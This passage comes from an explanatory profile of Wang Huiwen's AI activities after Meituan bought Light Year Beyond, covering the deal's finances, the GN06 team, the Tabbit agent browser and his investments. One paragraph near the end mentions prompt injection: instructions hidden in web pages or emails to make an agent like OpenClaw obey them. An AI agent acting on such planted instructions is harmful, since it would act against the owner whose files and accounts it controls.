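The Cayman company's accounts suggest the opposite. Its book value on the day of the sale was $283,594,331, but Meituan paid the company's shareholders $233,673,600. The difference of $49,920,731 is within $80,000 of the sum Wang had promised in February.

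The most likely explanation is that Wang put in $50 million as a contribution to the company, not as payment for his shares. The filing could then be correct that his shares had cost him nothing. This inference rests on a close match between two numbers, and Meituan does not confirm it. The extra money could also have been a loan from Wang, which the company might have repaid separately, or it could have come from other investors who received less than they had paid in.

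If the $50 million was Wang's and was not a loan, he did not get it back in the sale. Where it went depends on what Meituan meant by "net cash". If the $285 million was the group's cash before subtracting the bonds, Meituan spent about $284 million on the sellers and bondholders to obtain $285 million, and Wang's money in effect paid off the bonds. If Meituan had already subtracted the bonds, it paid $233.7 million for a group with $285 million left after its debts, and gained about $51 million. The first reading is favoured by the near match between the $284 million total and the net cash. The second is possible because the Beijing company had a book value of 348 million yuan, excluding OneFlow, which Finet thought might be mainly investors' cash. On either reading, the purchase cost Meituan little or nothing, apart from the later costs of running the business.

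### A rescue or a purchase of talent?

Li called the deal a bailout, and the timing supports that. Meituan was still planning to re-elect Wang on June 8, so his departure was probably not part of a long-prepared takeover. Momentum Works' *Why did Meituan buy a generative AI company* (2023) also suggests that Wang Xing was partly helping an old comrade. It calls the deal fair for Meituan and for the investors, who recovered their cash without gain or loss.

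"Bailout" is a slightly odd word, however, for a company with $285 million. Light Year Beyond still had money but had lost the person whom investors had backed before there was a product. The investors could probably have recovered most of their money if the company had closed and distributed its cash. A buyer could add speed and employ the 70 staff, so on this view the sale rescued the team more than the investors.

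Meituan said the purchase would give it "leading AGI technology and talents" and make it more competitive in AI. Wang Xing had told investors on May 25 that Meituan was developing its own large model but had nothing to show yet. TMTPost reports that Meituan also promised to support Light Year Beyond's research after the purchase.

The price fits this explanation poorly, because Meituan paid almost nothing for the talent. Investors had valued Light Year Beyond at about $1.15 billion in May, and in June it sold for roughly the amount of cash it held. Finet reported that MiniMax was raising money that month at a valuation of $1.2 billion, so the market for Chinese AI companies had not collapsed. If several buyers had badly wanted the team, at least one might well have offered more. Perhaps one did and Wang preferred Meituan, but there is no evidence of a rival bid.

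The terms therefore look more like a rescue than a contest for talent, though Meituan had good reason to accept a trained team and control of OneFlow at that price. It was less clear how much of the team Meituan could keep. According to KrASIA, Yuan Jinhui launched a new venture in August, with Wang as an adviser and investor.

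## What has he done and said about AI since the sale?

Wang's first known AI investment after the sale was in SiliconFlow (硅基流动), which OneFlow's founder, Yuan Jinhui, started in August 2023. KrASIA calls the company SiliconCloud, which is the name of its main service. SiliconFlow runs AI models on its servers and charges other businesses to use them. Yuan's experience at OneFlow fitted this business well, since it has to use its chips efficiently to make money.

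Wang was an adviser to SiliconFlow and an angel investor, putting in an undisclosed amount of his own money at the earliest stage. In June 2026, SiliconFlow raised more than 2 billion yuan, according to *硅基流动完成新一轮超20亿元融资*, a news item from 钛媒体, TMTPost's Chinese edition. That is about what the whole of Light Year Beyond had cost Meituan. The investors included the travel agency Ctrip and the chip designer Biren. 钛媒体's list of investors is incomplete and does not include Wang, who could have kept his original shares without joining the round.

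He went back to Meituan in April 2024, ten months after resigning because of his health. Wang Xing told staff in a memo that Wang Huiwen would be a part-time consultant as he "gradually recovers his health". TechNode reported that he would help with strategy, technology and new businesses. He had been an honorary adviser since stepping back in 2020, so the new title suggests Meituan now expected him to do some work.

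### GN06 and Wow

KrASIA reported that by late 2024 Wang, a part-time consultant, was leading GN06, a Meituan group working on chatbots, including AI companions that play a character and keep the user company. The group reported directly to him and worked outside Meituan's main businesses and apart from its existing AI teams, including the one building large language models. KrASIA's only source for this independence was an unnamed person close to Meituan. GN06's job advertisements also suggest that the team was experimental and that Wang was closely involved, since they described its mission as encouraging AI experiments and had him overseeing interviews for product and operations staff.

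In February 2023 he had wanted only research and development staff. Now he was choosing people to design an app and find users for it, work much closer to what he had done at Meituan. KrASIA names six leading Chinese AI start-ups, including MiniMax and Moonshot AI, that had also turned from building a Chinese OpenAI to developing applications.

GN06's main product was Wow, an app in which users created characters and chose their personalities, voices and appearance. Wang probably did not originate it, because it came out in November 2023, five months before his return, although he could have advised on it informally. *美团每年砸百亿做AI，王兴不想只做外卖生意* (陈, 2026), an article on Meituan's AI spending, says GN06 grew out of Meituan's early AI team and Light Year Beyond, which would explain why Wow predates his return.

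The team had been hiring quickly since the summer of 2024, for jobs from programming to data analysis, and its advertisements listed North America as a priority market. KrASIA does not explain why. The business was very different from the one Wang knew, because a companion app needs no local sales teams or couriers, and Meituan's restaurants and delivery network would not have helped in America.

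At the end of October 2024, Meituan also released Miaoshua, an app that makes images from users' photographs. KrASIA mentions it alongside GN06 but does not say which team made it.

### What became of the team?

Meituan had made food delivery and AI its two priorities for 2025. According to KrASIA's *Meituan hires top talent Pan Xin as it doubles down on AI*, when the delivery price war began, the company responded by giving priority to its foundation models, the general-purpose models that other AI products run on. It scaled back Wow and Miaoshua after giving the apps little time to succeed, and recruitment for GN06 slowed. Meituan was still hiring for AI elsewhere, particularly people to train models and add AI to its existing services.

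KrASIA also cites a report by the Chinese technology site Leiphone that Liu Jiong, the former head of the Light Year team, moved in November 2025 to a new post under Li Shubin, who ran Meituan's platform. KrASIA interprets the move as part of a wider effort to bring Meituan's scattered AI projects together.

This makes it harder to tell who was in charge of GN06. In 2024, KrASIA reported that the team answered directly to Wang. A year later it described GN06 as the internal name of the Light Year team and Liu as that team's former head, without mentioning Wang's position. Perhaps Liu managed the team day to day while Wang supervised, or perhaps Wang had already handed it over. It is also unclear whether Wang kept his formal posts at Light Year Beyond's Beijing company. He is rumoured to have given them up that same November, but this is unconfirmed, and KrASIA's account of the reorganisation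 does not mention it.

GN06 was still operating in November 2026, when 陈 listed its work as AI companionship, creative tools, agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by operating software) and a web browser called Tabbit. Companionship was still part of the team's work two years after Wang was recruiting for it. 陈 does not mention Wow, so the app may have continued on a smaller scale or been replaced.

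### Tabbit

Tabbit, a browser with a built-in AI agent, is the best documented product of the team that Meituan bought. The user can describe a job that involves several websites, such as comparing prices and putting them in a table, and the agent opens the pages and carries out the steps.

Meituan opened Tabbit to public testing on March 2, 2026, according to 陆 (2026) in *曾经日耗千万“养虾”，王莆中聊美团AI应用四阶段*. It released version 1.0 on June 9. *美团王兴再谈AI投资 称不超财务能力盲目投入* (王) credits it to the Light Year team and reports that the agent's success rate had risen from 53.1% in March to 91.8%. The basic version was free, and a professional version with more automation cost 9.9 yuan a week.

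That is a large improvement, but it doesn't require the agent to have become nearly twice as good at each action, because errors add up over a long task. In a hypothetical ten-step task where every step must be right, an agent with a success rate of about 94% per step would complete the task 53% of the time, and one with a rate of about 99% would complete it 92% of the time. Wang does not report how long the test tasks were, who judged them or whether Meituan used the same ones in both months. If the June tasks were easier, the comparison would be meaningless.

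Other companies may also deserve some of the credit. Tabbit can use models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot AI as well as Meituan's LongCat. If any of these improved between March and June, Tabbit could have improved with them.

王 does not mention Wang Huiwen, and there is no evidence that he worked on Tabbit or on LongCat, which comes from a separate team under Cai Xunliang (蔡勋梁). Meituan released LongCat-2.0 three weeks after Tabbit 1.0. China Economic Review's *China’s Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips* (2026) reports that LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and that Meituan developed it on 50,000 Chinese-made processors. Other businesses may use it for free. LongCat is much closer than Tabbit to what Wang had promised in 2023, but Meituan built it with a different team. The team it had bought from him made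 a browser that relied partly on other companies' models.

Tabbit's place in Meituan's plans is unclear. In August 2026, Wang Xing said that Meituan would not become a "token factory", a business that sells its models' output by the unit, and that he wanted its models and AI products to support its main business (每日经济新闻, *美团王兴：AI模型和产品将用于支持主业发展，不会成为“Token工厂”*, 2026). Tabbit, a general-purpose browser, does that only indirectly. It could bring in orders if people began asking an agent to order lunch instead of opening Meituan's app, but 陈 judged in November that Meituan's AI products for consumers had not yet reached any scale. The browser is also a small part of Meituan's AI effort. 陈 cites a Meituan executive who put the company's AI spending at more than 10 billion yuan a year, roughly five times what it had paid for Light Year Beyond.

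### An investment in Moonshot AI

While his old team built applications, Wang invested in Moonshot AI, which was still trying to build a leading model. Moonshot makes Kimi, one of the models that Tabbit can use. In December 2025 the company raised $500 million at a valuation of $4.3 billion. TechNode (2025) names Wang, Alibaba and Tencent among the existing investors whose demand exceeded the shares on offer. Wang had therefore invested before this round, but TechNode does not give the date.

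It looks like a good investment so far. Moonshot raised another $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of more than $20 billion, according to Fortune (2026). That was over four times its valuation five months earlier, although Wang's shares would have gained less because each round creates new shares. Fortune also reports that Moonshot was preparing to list in Hong Kong. MiniMax, whose valuation in mid-2023 was close to Light Year Beyond's, had listed there in January.

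The size of Wang's stake is unknown, and it is not certain whose money it was. Fortune lists Meituan, not Wang, among Moonshot's backers, and 陈 also counts Moonshot among Meituan's investments. Wang and Meituan may each have a stake. One of the reports may instead have attributed Meituan's investment to Wang, its co-founder, but TechNode names him alongside two companies, which makes that mistake less likely.

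### The OpenClaw call

Early on February 7, 2026, almost exactly three years after his first post about AI, Wang published another appeal. He wrote that any team starting a business related to OpenClaw and "needing financing is welcome to contact me", as translated in Deep News' *Wang Huiwen Issues New Entrepreneurial Call, What Industry is OpenClaw Targeting?*.

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers. Its developer released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot, then renamed it Moltbot after a trademark dispute with the American AI company Anthropic, and then OpenClaw in early 2026. Because the code is free, a new company can build on it without first training a model. The company might, for example, run the agent for customers who cannot install it themselves, or adapt it to a particular trade.

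The agent is useful because it can act on its owner's files and accounts, but this also makes it risky. A mistake can delete a file or send a message, not just produce a bad answer as a chatbot's would. Someone can also hide instructions in a web page or an email, hoping the agent will obey them. Five days after Wang's appeal, Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* that security experts were urging caution.

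Wang was not hiring, although Deep News describes the appeal as a call for talent. His offer was much vaguer than his $50 million plan of 2023, because he mentioned no amount, terms or role for himself. "Contact me" was not a promise to invest, since it could equally mean that he would introduce founders to other investors. The new appeal most resembles the first of his three posts in 2023, except that this time he did not offer to join a team.

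Wang may well have financed teams privately, but no investment that followed from the appeal had become public by early December 2026.

Meituan's own experience suggests one difficulty such teams would face. In February and March 2026, the company encouraged all its employees to "raise shrimp", Chinese internet slang for running OpenClaw, which has a lobster as its mascot. According to 陆, Wang Puzhong, who runs Meituan's main business in China, later said this had cost more than 10 million yuan a day and that the agents' errors had interfered with real operations. An agent calls a model many times during one task, and each call costs money. Meituan's divisions began setting up their own AI groups in April, and Wang Puzhong said AI had started to produce value in the company's product work by July. 陆 does not connect any of this with Wang Huiwen.

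Wang has made very few public statements about AI since the sale. One was the OpenClaw appeal, in which he did not explain why he thought the agent mattered. In 2023 he asked for recruits who wanted AI to benefit humanity, but he has made no known public statement on AI risk, safety, regulation or open models.
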